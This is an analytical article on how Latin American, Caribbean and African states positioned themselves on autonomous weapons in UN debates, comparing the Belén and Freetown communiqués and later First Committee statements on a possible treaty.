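# Latin American and African regional positions on autonomous weapons in UN debates

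## The UN debate on autonomous weapons and where the two regions stood before 2023

More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, a political declaration on autonomous weapons, in Costa Rica in February 2023. Representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted another, the Freetown Communiqué, in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Both call for the urgent negotiation of a treaty. These governments' support matters because African, Latin American and Caribbean states together hold 87 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, which took up the subject while talks in Geneva were stalled.

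In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published in Just Security a month after the Costa Rica meeting, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called the Belén text the first communiqué on autonomous weapons from any regional meeting. But many of the governments at the meeting had already wanted a treaty for years, some since 2014. Their later statements and votes are therefore signs of the communiqué's influence only where they differ from the governments' earlier positions.

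### Terms

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. The definition covers a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever matches a stored radar signature, but not one whose pilot picks each target by remote control. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used much the same wording in a 2013 report, which Chile and Mexico quoted at length in *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). The sensor-data criterion appears in *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), by Argentina and nine other states. UN titles usually include the word "lethal", but the roadmap's ten sponsors objected to it, arguing that lethality is an effect of how someone uses a weapon, not a property of the weapon.

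Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep enough control over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. States have never agreed on a definition. The roadmap's sponsors divided the concept into human judgment, in which a person decides on the use of the weapon, and human intervention, in which operators can supervise the weapon, redirect it and abort its operation. They added that a lethal system that has not identified its targets before activation is by definition outside meaningful human control. Read strictly, this rule would cover a large part of the weapons under discussion, which helps to explain why states with advanced militaries prefer looser terms.

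A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol to an existing treaty, that imposes legal obligations on the states that join it. Declarations and codes of conduct are not legally binding.

Most supporters of a treaty want it to combine prohibitions and regulations. During the 2022 talks, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, described this approach as banning weapons that by their nature cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and limiting the use of the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has said that such limits could restrict where, when and for how long a weapon operates, the types of target and the scale of force, and could require human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

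### Geneva and New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the talks began in 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts, which now runs them, dates from 2017. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be the convention's sixth protocol, so several proposals call it "Protocol VI".

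The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can stop a proposal that all the others accept. In late 2021 the Group's Belgian chair circulated a draft report that would have given a new Group a mandate to negotiate an instrument. On 8 December, the last day, a small number of states including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia used the consensus rule to remove the mandate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). The rule also covers procedure. In March 2022 Russia refused to let the Group meet in formal mode, and two of the session's five days passed before discussion could start, according to Acheson's *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022).

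The General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament and international security. It meets in New York each October, and every UN member has a seat. A majority of those voting can adopt a draft resolution, which then goes to the full Assembly. On 1 November 2023 the committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by majority vote. It held 21 votes that day on eight resolutions on conventional weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

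Assembly resolutions do not themselves oblige states to disarm, but a majority can use one to open treaty negotiations. Docherty and Wareham cite the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which began through the Assembly. However, a majority cannot make the major military powers join the resulting treaty. Defenders of the CCW have used this argument from the start. In 2013, the United States told the First Committee that the convention brings together states with diverse security concerns, including those already building autonomy into their weapons.

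The choice of forum also affects whether many Caribbean and African states take part in the decision at all, since New York is the only forum where all of them have a vote. The CCW has 128 parties, up from the 125 that the Arms Control Association counted in 2022, which leaves more than 60 UN members outside. The official report of the Group's 2022 session (United Nations, 2022) lists Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and most of Spanish-speaking Latin America among the participating parties, but not the Bahamas, Barbados, Guyana, Haiti or Jamaica. Among African states, it lists Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Madagascar, Sierra Leone and South Africa, but not Ghana, Kenya, Namibia or Nigeria. The list is only a rough guide to membership, since a party may have sent no one. States missing from it may also have been active in Geneva, as Nigeria was when it co-sponsored several proposals at that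 session.

### What a communiqué can do

A communiqué is a political text that participants adopt at the end of a conference. It needs no ratification, and a government that later ignores it or votes against it breaks no law. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), for instance, the representatives "commit" to supporting negotiations, but no body checks whether they do.

Diplomats drafting a statement for New York can reuse wording from a regional text that their government has already accepted, and they can cite the text as the region's position when they speak to undecided neighbours. Delegates at later conferences can also build on it, as the West African representatives did when they noted the Belén Communiqué and a declaration by the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) in their own preamble. Such citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find. Similar wording without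 a citation is much weaker evidence, because the main phrases were in use long before 2023.

### Statements and calls for a ban, 2013 to 2019

Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and Mexico from Latin America, and Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Sierra Leone from Africa, spoke at the first UN debate on autonomous weapons, in the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Sierra Leone hosted the Freetown conference more than a decade later.

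States first spoke about autonomous weapons in the First Committee in October 2013. Costa Rica asked states to consider national moratoria on developing, producing and using them and to discuss an eventual ban, according to the extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013). Egypt wanted regulations in place before anyone developed or deployed the weapons. Ecuador and South Africa asked only for more discussion.

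Some Latin American states quickly hardened their positions. In October 2014 Cuba and Ecuador called for a pre-emptive ban, which Cuba wanted to be legally binding and adopted under the UN or the CCW. Nigeria, speaking for the African states jointly as the African Group, was more cautious. It called the manufacture of such weapons a threshold that raised ethical, legal, moral and technical issues, praised the work in Geneva and urged states to stay engaged, but did not ask for new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014). A year later Algeria wanted a clear legal framework, and Botswana doubted that the weapons could meet the standards of international law. Mexico argued that autonomous weapons were in principle unable to respect the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, so states had to regulate them before anyone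 used them. Costa Rica's mission and the campaign held a briefing for delegates during that session, according to the campaign's *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015).

By October 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 30 states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons (*Country Views on Killer Robots*, 2019). Fifteen were Latin American and eight were African, together more than three quarters of the list. Costa Rica had been on it since April 2016. The campaign is an advocacy group and had an interest in a long list, but it dated every entry and noted that China's position was narrower.

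According to the same document, 93 states had spoken about autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum by then. None belonged to CARICOM, and only four ECOWAS members had spoken in their own name: Burkina Faso, Ghana, Mali and Sierra Leone. Of those four, only Ghana was on the list of states seeking a ban.

Group positions covered many of these silent states. In March 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement, whose 125 members include most of Africa and the Caribbean, called in a working paper for a legally binding international instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations". The Belén Communiqué repeated nearly the same wording five years later. In April 2018 a group of African states recommended negotiating a binding instrument "at the earliest" and banning systems that are not under human control. The campaign did not treat such papers as a substitute for national policy and kept asking the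 movement's members for their own statements. Even so, a Caribbean or West African state that first called for a treaty after 2023 was usually repeating a position its group had already taken.

### Proposals for a treaty, 2021 and 2022

In early 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, adopted Resolution 473 on artificial intelligence and robotics. The commissioners held that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework*. The commissioners serve as independent experts, so the resolution did not commit African governments. Sierra Leone still raised it at UN talks in Geneva that year and asked other states to put it into effect through a new legally binding framework.

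The African Group also called for new law in Geneva that year. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) shows Namibia speaking for the group on 3 December. This is probably the 2021 statement that the West African representatives described in the Freetown Communiqué as a demand for a treaty using prohibitions and regulations to keep weapons under meaningful human control. They supported a treaty and were writing more than two years later, but their description fits the African states' 2018 recommendation.

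Latin American and African states also worked together in a smaller coalition that grew during 2021. In August the Philippines spoke for itself, Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, Sierra Leone and Uruguay, joined by El Salvador and Palestine. Argentina and Ecuador had joined by September, making it the Group of 10. By December it was the Group of 11, with Nigeria among its speakers. Sierra Leone, Palestine, Panama and the Philippines delivered its statements on 2 and 3 December. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which hosted the two later conferences, were therefore already working together in Geneva. Brazil, Chile and Mexico formed a separate trio, and Cuba spoke for itself. All of them were in the mainstream, since Human Rights Watch (2021) found that most CCW parties that spoke at the September session wanted a new binding instrument.

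Members of the coalition turned their demand into draft law in 2022. In their roadmap, Argentina and nine other states asked the Group of Governmental Experts to recommend a mandate for open-ended negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Eleven states, including Argentina and six others from Latin America, sponsored *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), which set out proposed articles. It would ban the development, possession, transfer and use of autonomous weapons that are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and whose use does not comply with humanitarian law. The draft joins these two conditions with "and", so read literally, the ban would cover only weapons that meet both. It would also require human control throughout a weapon's life, a register of autonomous weapons, legal reviews of new systems and annual reports.

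Chile and Mexico proposed banning any autonomous weapon that humans cannot control, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the remaining autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on the area and duration of use, and an operator able to interrupt an attack.

Nine Latin American states, Nigeria and Sierra Leone also joined a broader working paper by Argentina and 22 other states (2022), several of them European. All these texts went to the CCW in Geneva, where one objection could block them. The region's treaty proposals were detailed before 2023, but their sponsors had not put them to a vote in New York.

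### The joint statement of October 2022

On 21 October 2022, Austria read out the first joint statement on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), on behalf of 70 states. Fifteen of the 70 were Latin American or Caribbean, and the Bahamas was the only CARICOM member. The four African states were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and Sierra Leone.

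| Text or group | All states | Latin American and Caribbean | CARICOM members among them | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States seeking a ban, October 2019 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Group of 11, December 2021 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Roadmap to a protocol, 2022 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Working paper by 23 states, 2022 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Joint statement, October 2022 | 70 | 15 | 1 | 4 |

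The 70 states spoke of "internationally agreed rules and limits" but did not ask for a treaty or for negotiations on one. They named principles and good practices among the possible measures, and urged all UN members to intensify their consideration of the issue. They endorsed combining prohibitions and regulations but left the legal form open. This allowed the United States and the United Kingdom, which had helped to remove the negotiating mandate ten months earlier, to join. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty, presents the breadth of the group as the main achievement and the wording as secondary.

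The statement was therefore weaker than the existing policy of most of its Latin American signatories, and a state's decision not to sign is weak evidence of its views. Brazil, Cuba, Panama and Nigeria did not sign, although Brazil and Cuba had long wanted a ban and Panama and Nigeria had co-sponsored Draft Protocol VI that same year. The 70 states also welcomed the regional conference that Costa Rica had announced for the following February. By then, Costa Rica and most of the Latin American states it invited already supported a treaty. Of the Caribbean governments it invited, only the Bahamas had put its name to any of these texts.

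## What the Belén and Freetown communiqués commit states to

### The conference in Costa Rica

The Costa Rican government and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation, held the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. It took place in Belén de Heredia, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), although many accounts place it in nearby San José. The communiqué is named after Belén.

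Thirteen states from outside the region sent observers to the Belén conference, as Docherty and Wareham reported in Just Security: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Nigeria was the only African observer. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, both told delegates they wanted a treaty.

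Sources differ on how many states adopted the communiqué. The Costa Rica News, The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023) and Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) all give 33. The ICRC's figures varied. Its *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), from March, gives "more than thirty". Its president then gave 33, in remarks carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2023), from May, gives 32.

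Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 UN members, so the highest figure, 33, would mean that the whole region adopted the text. Docherty, who spoke at the conference, and Wareham wrote only of "nearly every country" and "over 30". Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) repeats the figure of 33 but names only 29 participants from the region, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Perhaps someone counted the region's states instead of the delegations, or a few governments joined without attending. "More than 30" is the safest figure, and the communiqué is weak evidence of the views of the four omitted states.

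Eleven of the 29 were CARICOM members, so the conference brought in Caribbean governments that, apart from the Bahamas, had not joined the earlier proposals or the joint statement.

### The Belén text

In the preamble, the delegates recognised that new technologies create problems for international peace and raise questions about the role of humans in war. They considered it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to keep individuals accountable and states responsible. They referred to humanitarian law, human rights law, the UN Charter and the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that appeals to humanity and public conscience. They accepted that existing law is not enough, since they wanted the international community to develop and strengthen it.

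In other recitals, the delegates presented their demand for a treaty as older than the conference. According to The Costa Rica News, they recalled their countries' part in the Geneva talks, the draft Protocol VI and the joint statement of October 2022. They also mentioned a January 2023 summit declaration that reaffirmed Latin America and the Caribbean as a zone of peace.

The operative part lists four actions. The states would work together to promote the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They would take an active part in advancing common positions for those negotiations and strengthen their cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia. They would also keep meeting as a region to develop possible recommendations for the CCW and other multilateral forums.

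These commitments are modest. Just Security and the ICRC both describe the states as affirming or acknowledging a "need" to work together to promote a negotiation. Governments that adopted the text did not promise to propose a negotiating mandate, vote for one or join any resulting treaty.

### Two later texts from the Americas

A month later, on 25 March 2023, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries (the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America, plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra) adopted a special communiqué in Santo Domingo. The text, published by the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB) as *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), cites the Belén conference and lists the same four actions, in places word for word. It is the clearest case of the Belén text shaping another, and it gave the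 wording the backing of presidents and prime ministers.

The leaders called for "negotiation" but dropped the word "urgent". They gave no reason in the text, though the wider membership, which included two NATO countries, may explain the change. They also mentioned the responsibility of non-state armed groups and the rights of victims, and named distinction (the duty to tell fighters from civilians), necessity and proportionality among the principles that should guide new rules.

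CARICOM states went further at a meeting in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023. CARICOM's crime and security agency, IMPACS, and the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general hosted it, working with Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde, spoke at the opening (CARICOM, 2023). Other bodies in the Americas had already taken up the subject. The ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons* mentions a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué of the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament.

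Under the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems, a treaty should ban "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems that can use force without meaningful human control, and systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). The treaty would regulate other autonomous weapons.

This formula probably did not come from the Belén text. In March, the ICRC had asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those "designed or used to apply force against persons", which is nearly the same wording, and it attended the Port of Spain meeting. Delegates in Costa Rica had heard a similar case in Docherty's talk, *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which concentrated on systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful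 human control. The Latin American and Caribbean states did not include a ban on either in their communiqué, but the smaller Caribbean group included both in its text.

Caribbean concerns also differed from those of the Geneva talks, which had dealt mostly with war. The declaration covers the diversion of weapons to criminals and terrorists, policing, border security and discrimination. It also calls for money and technical help so that small states can take part in negotiations, according to Richards (2023), in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"*. National statements at the meeting varied in firmness. Trinidad and Tobago repeated its support for new binding rules and Belize encouraged its neighbours to help start treaty negotiations, while Barbados mentioned both the ethical concerns and the weapons' potential military advantage.

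### The conference in Freetown

Sierra Leone held the first African regional conference on autonomous weapons on 17 and 18 April 2024. In *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio*, President Bio (2024) credited his country's mission in Geneva with leading the preparations and thanked a civil society partner, the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law. The official theme included the phrase "a path towards the negotiation process of a legally binding instrument", so governments knew the intended result before they arrived.

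The Freetown conference had a direct link to Costa Rica. On 4 April the mission briefed ECOWAS ambassadors in Geneva on the conference, according to AYV News' *Freetown to host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024). Costa Rica's ambassador, Christian Guillermet Fernández, spoke at the briefing. He had helped present the Belén Communiqué the year before as a vice minister. Bio told the conference that the search for a common approach in Latin America and the Caribbean had "deeply encouraged" his government, but he gave the UN as the immediate reason for the meeting. The Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and in December 2023 the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

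The communiqué identifies its adopters only as "representatives of ECOWAS Member States", without naming or counting them. Sierra Leone's foreign ministry wrote of "ECOWAS Foreign Ministers", security experts and AI specialists in This Day's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024). *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region* (Conteh, 2024) lists the foreign ministers of Sierra Leone and The Gambia and the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, Abdel-Fatau Musah, among the speakers. Nakamitsu sent a video message. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, a director in the African Union's peace and security department, represented the African Union, and his contribution is published as *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (Bah, 2024).

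Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are the doubtful cases. They had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, but the withdrawal took effect only on 29 January 2025, according to UNOWAS, the UN office for the region. They were therefore still members during the conference, and the phrase "ECOWAS Member States" formally includes them. However, published accounts do not place any of the three in Freetown. ICRC (2025) also lists none of them among the 11 of 15 members that attended another ECOWAS meeting in 2024, on humanitarian law, though this is only indirect evidence. Without other proof, the communiqué is not a reliable guide to the policy of these governments, especially that of Mali, which had voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution.

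The conference introduced several of the other members to the subject. Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva and the chief organiser, said in an interview that some ECOWAS states had not joined the CCW or had taken no part in the global discussions (Ighobor 2024, *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*).

### The Freetown text

The preamble to ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) first addresses the effects of new technologies on security and geopolitics. The representatives then recognised that artificial intelligence could support economic growth if countries develop and share it equitably, but could otherwise deepen inequality and foster prejudice and "digital dehumanization". They also voiced concern about deadly force without meaningful human control.

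In the next recitals, the representatives linked West Africa's armed conflicts and terrorism to the poor international regulation of arms traffic. They feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and that criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups would acquire them. In their view, the spread of these weapons could start arms races, escalate conflicts and undo the region's efforts to build peace through economic and political integration. They concluded that new binding rules were needed to strengthen humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law.

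The remaining recitals cite earlier texts, including the Belén Communiqué, the CARICOM Declaration, Resolution 473 and the African Group's 2021 statement. Four commitments follow, which closely match the four actions in the Belén Communiqué.

| Subject | Belén, February 2023 | Freetown, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an instrument with prohibitions and regulations | Support the urgent negotiation of an instrument with "specific" prohibitions and regulations |
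| Common positions | Take an active part in advancing them | Strengthen regional cooperation and advance them |
| Partners | Strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia | Promote dialogue with the same groups |
| Further regional work | Continue talks, with possible recommendations for the CCW and other forums | Endorse work towards a common regional position and help to implement it |

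The shared structure of the two communiqués is better evidence of borrowing than the phrase "prohibitions and regulations", which the Non-Aligned Movement had already used in 2018. A small difference in wording also suggests borrowing. The published Freetown communiqué ends its first commitment with "ethical principles", but Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes it with "ethical perspectives", the Belén wording.

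The West African wording is slightly firmer. The representatives "commit" to support negotiations, while the Latin American and Caribbean states recognised a need to promote them. The fourth commitment is harder to interpret because the representatives endorse "working towards the emergence" of a common position and, in the same sentence, describe that position as articulated in the communiqué. Either the position already exists and consists of little more than support for a treaty, or the members still have to agree on what the treaty should contain.

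The reasons behind the two texts differ more than the commitments do. The delegates in Costa Rica were mainly concerned with the conduct of war: who controls a weapon, who answers for its use and how it affects human dignity. Those in Freetown shared these concerns but added trafficking, terrorism, non-state armed groups and unequal access to technology. This brought them closer to the Caribbean states, which had also worried about diversion and digital dehumanisation seven months earlier. West Africa's recent wars are enough to explain the concern with armed groups, so the drafters did not necessarily take it from the Caribbean.

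### What the wording leaves open

Neither communiqué defines an autonomous weapons system. The Belén communiqué refers to "autonomy in weapons systems", without specifying a class of weapon. The Tico Times printed the ICRC's definition alongside its news report.

Neither text commits states to a particular forum for the negotiations. The Belén text mentions both the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed this as a decision to work outside the CCW, but the wording keeps the CCW as an option. The Freetown commitments mention no forum. The Caribbean states were more definite. They encouraged work in the General Assembly and other inclusive forums, though they did not say that the treaty talks must take place there.

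Both texts also lack a deadline. The omission looks deliberate in the Freetown communiqué, because Bio and Nakamitsu both mentioned the Secretary-General's target of 2026, and the representatives noted his call for a treaty in their preamble but left out the year.

There is a good case for such open wording. Article 36 conceded that the Belén text contains no roadmap but argued that it commits states to a clear common goal, gives other regions a model and brings in Caribbean states that have no seat in the CCW. Some of these states would probably not have endorsed a more precise text. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, while Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico was chairing the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. All three countries could accept a sentence that mentioned both the CCW and other forums.

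The states agreed to have a treaty without agreeing on what it would ban. In May 2023 the ICRC criticised the Geneva group for a similar weakness. The group had concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, without saying which weapons those are. The ICRC thought this added nothing to existing law. In the same statement it welcomed the Belén Communiqué, although the word "prohibitions" on its own gives even less guidance than the Geneva group's conclusion.

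Supporters have offered their own accounts of what the states wanted. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, suggested in *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) that they wanted to ban certain systems, "such as those that target humans". Gberie told Ighobor that the Freetown text supports a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. That is a fair reading of the preamble, but the commitments do not include such a prohibition. The two communiqués can therefore be used to test whether a government later supported negotiations, but they are poor evidence of what it wanted from them.

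### One weapon under four texts

An invented example shows how much remains undecided. Suppose an army buys a small munition for use against infantry. An operator marks two square kilometres on a map, sets a twenty-minute limit and launches the munition. It searches the area with a heat sensor and a camera, and attacks people who match a stored profile. The operator does not see or approve the individual targets.

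A treaty modelled on the CARICOM Declaration would ban this munition because it applies force against persons, even with limits on area and time and a button to call off the attack. If the manufacturer changed the target profile so that the munition struck only unattended radar equipment, the ban on anti-personnel systems would no longer apply. States would then regulate the weapon rather than ban it, unless it was unpredictable or uncontrollable.

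Under the Belén text, the answer depends on whether the operator's settings amount to meaningful human control, and states in the region had already disagreed on that. Argentina and its partners in the 2022 roadmap held that a lethal system is outside such control if it has not identified its targets before activation. By that rule the munition is illegal. Chile and Mexico had treated limits on area and time as conditions for using the autonomous weapons that remain lawful. They might allow the munition if its effects were predictable and the operator could interrupt the attack. All three states took part in the Costa Rica conference. The communiqué's two main concerns do not settle the matter either. The operator is easy to hold accountable, because one person chose the place and the time, but a machine that picks out human beings by heat and shape clearly dehumanises war.

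The Ibero-American communiqué gives slightly more guidance because it calls for new rules to be guided by the principle of distinction. Under that principle, using a munition that cannot distinguish soldiers from farmers would be unlawful in a village, but might be lawful on a stretch of front line without civilians. This restricts where an army may use the munition without banning it.

In Freetown the representatives promised to support "specific prohibitions" but did not say what these should be. The closest they came to a test was in the preamble, which notes but does not adopt the Secretary-General's formula for a ban on lethal systems that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law. A munition whose operator marks out the area it attacks would probably escape that ban, since the operator has some control over it and it has lawful uses. The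 representatives' fears suggest a different kind of rule, a control on transfers, because an armed group that obtained the munition could mark out a crowded market as easily as a battlefield.

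## How the communiqués appear in First Committee statements

### Three grades of influence

The simplest sign that a communiqué influenced a First Committee statement is that the delegate mentions it by name. Another is distinctive wording that appears in the communiqué and in few other texts. The strongest is a demand that the state had not made before the conference.

A new demand in a delegation's statement shows a change of position, while citations of a communiqué or its distinctive wording show only that the delegation used the text. Costa Rica, for example, had supported a ban since 2016, so it could cite the Belén Communiqué in 2023 without changing its position.

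Even then, something other than the conference may have caused the change. In July 2023, five months after Belén and nine months before Freetown, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. On 5 October, in the first week of the First Committee's session, he and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to act. After the Caribbean conference in September, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also asked governments to raise autonomous weapons in their national and group statements to the committee and to sponsor a resolution.

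Kiribati, a Pacific state that took no part in the Belén conference, asked in October 2023 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on systems "designed or used to target humans". Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots reported this in the First Committee newsletter of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2023). A Caribbean government that made the same request that month might also have done so even if the Belén conference had not taken place.

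### Who named the Belén Communiqué

The committee debated conventional weapons on 23 October 2023, eight months after the Belén conference. Eight Latin American states spoke on their own behalf that morning, according to the official UN record, *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). All eight had taken part in the conference, but only Costa Rica, the host, named the communiqué. Its ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, told the committee that her country had "carried the spirit of Belén" to Trinidad and Tobago, where Caribbean states adopted their own declaration. She also asked states to heed the call for a treaty by 2026, a deadline she credited to the Secretary-General and the ICRC, not to the communiqué.

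Five of the other seven governments supported a binding instrument without mentioning the Belén communiqué. Colombia wanted one to regulate autonomous weapons, and Guatemala wanted one to prohibit the use of artificial intelligence in new weapons. Chile thought a binding mechanism "would be a step in the right direction" and supported the Group of Governmental Experts. El Salvador called the CCW the appropriate forum for discussions towards a treaty. Argentina recalled the additional protocol to the CCW that it had proposed with other countries before the communiqué.

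Mexico supported the draft resolution on autonomous weapons and wanted the First Committee to consider the subject in depth, but did not ask for a treaty. Uruguay did not mention the weapons, although it had belonged to the Group of 11 in Geneva.

The largest group of countries to cite the Belén communiqué did so in writing. The General Assembly requested views on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and the Secretary-General published them in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Twenty-two countries, 19 of them Latin American, sent the Ibero-American communiqué of March 2023 as their joint reply. It lists Belén's four actions after the words "Echoing that communiqué". The signatories include Brazil, Cuba, Mexico and Uruguay, as well as Nicaragua, which was not among the known participants at Belén.

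The joint reply shows that 19 Latin American governments still accepted the Belén wording in May 2024, although they were reusing a 14-month-old text. The English version calls for "urgent negotiation", but SEGIB's published text lacks the word "urgent". The difference may come from editing, and the leaders probably did not mean to soften the Belén demand.

Agreement on that wording did not settle the choice of forum. On the same day, Argentina sent a separate reply that called the CCW "the appropriate forum" but accepted that discussions elsewhere might also be useful.

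In 2025, even Costa Rica discussed autonomous weapons without citing its own conference. Chan-Valverde (2025), in *First Committee, Conventional Weapons*, asked for "legally binding instruments that prohibit fully autonomous weapons systems" and for strict export controls on dual-use technology. She mentioned no forum or deadline. She did refer to regional work on other weapons, praising Central American and Andean road maps on firearms and ammunition. Her phrase "fully autonomous weapons" was the campaigners' term in the 2010s, whereas the Belén text refers to "autonomy in weapons systems".

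The table compares statements from October 2023 and October 2025, so it does not show how often delegations cited either communiqué in 2024 or 2026. The entries for Brazil, Haiti and Equatorial Guinea are based on WILPF's published summary.

| Speaker | Year | Belén or Freetown named? | Treaty requested? | Forum or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARICOM, general debate | 2023 | No, but named its own declaration | Yes | Discussion beyond the CCW |
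| CARICOM, conventional weapons debate | 2023 | No | Weapons not mentioned | None |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Belén | Yes | By 2026 |
| Argentina | 2023 | No | Yes | Protocol to the CCW |
| Brazil | 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | Continued CCW work |
| Chile | 2023 | No | Yes | Supported the CCW group |
| Colombia, Guatemala | 2023 | No | Yes | None |
| El Salvador | 2023 | No | Yes | CCW |
| Haiti | 2023 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
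| Mexico | 2023 | No | No | First Committee, for discussion |
| Uruguay | 2023 | No | Weapons not mentioned | None |
| Equatorial Guinea | 2023 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Lesotho | 2023 | No | No | None |
| Burkina Faso, Mauritania, Senegal, South Africa, Togo | 2023 | No | Weapons not mentioned | None |
| Costa Rica | 2025 | No | Yes | None |
| Sierra Leone | 2025 | No, but used the Freetown conference theme | Yes | None |

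### How much silence proves

A statement may leave out the communiqués for lack of time. Delegates had five minutes for a national statement and seven for a group statement. When the 23 October debate opened, the committee still had 205 speakers to hear in four days. Some delegations, including Egypt's, read out a short version of their statement and submitted a longer one.

One speech can be misleading, as CARICOM's two statements that month show. In the general debate, Jamaica announced on the group's behalf that CARICOM supported a treaty. Three weeks later, on 23 October, it spoke for the group about illegal firearms, which account for most murders in the region, and did not mention autonomous weapons. Mexico did not ask for a treaty in October 2023, but this was not a change of policy. Mexico and Chile had proposed elements of a treaty in 2022, and Mexico joined the 22-country reply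 in 2024.

Omitting the communiqué is more informative when a delegate discusses autonomous weapons and asks for a treaty, as five Latin American delegates did that morning. They could have cited the text but evidently did not think it would strengthen their case.

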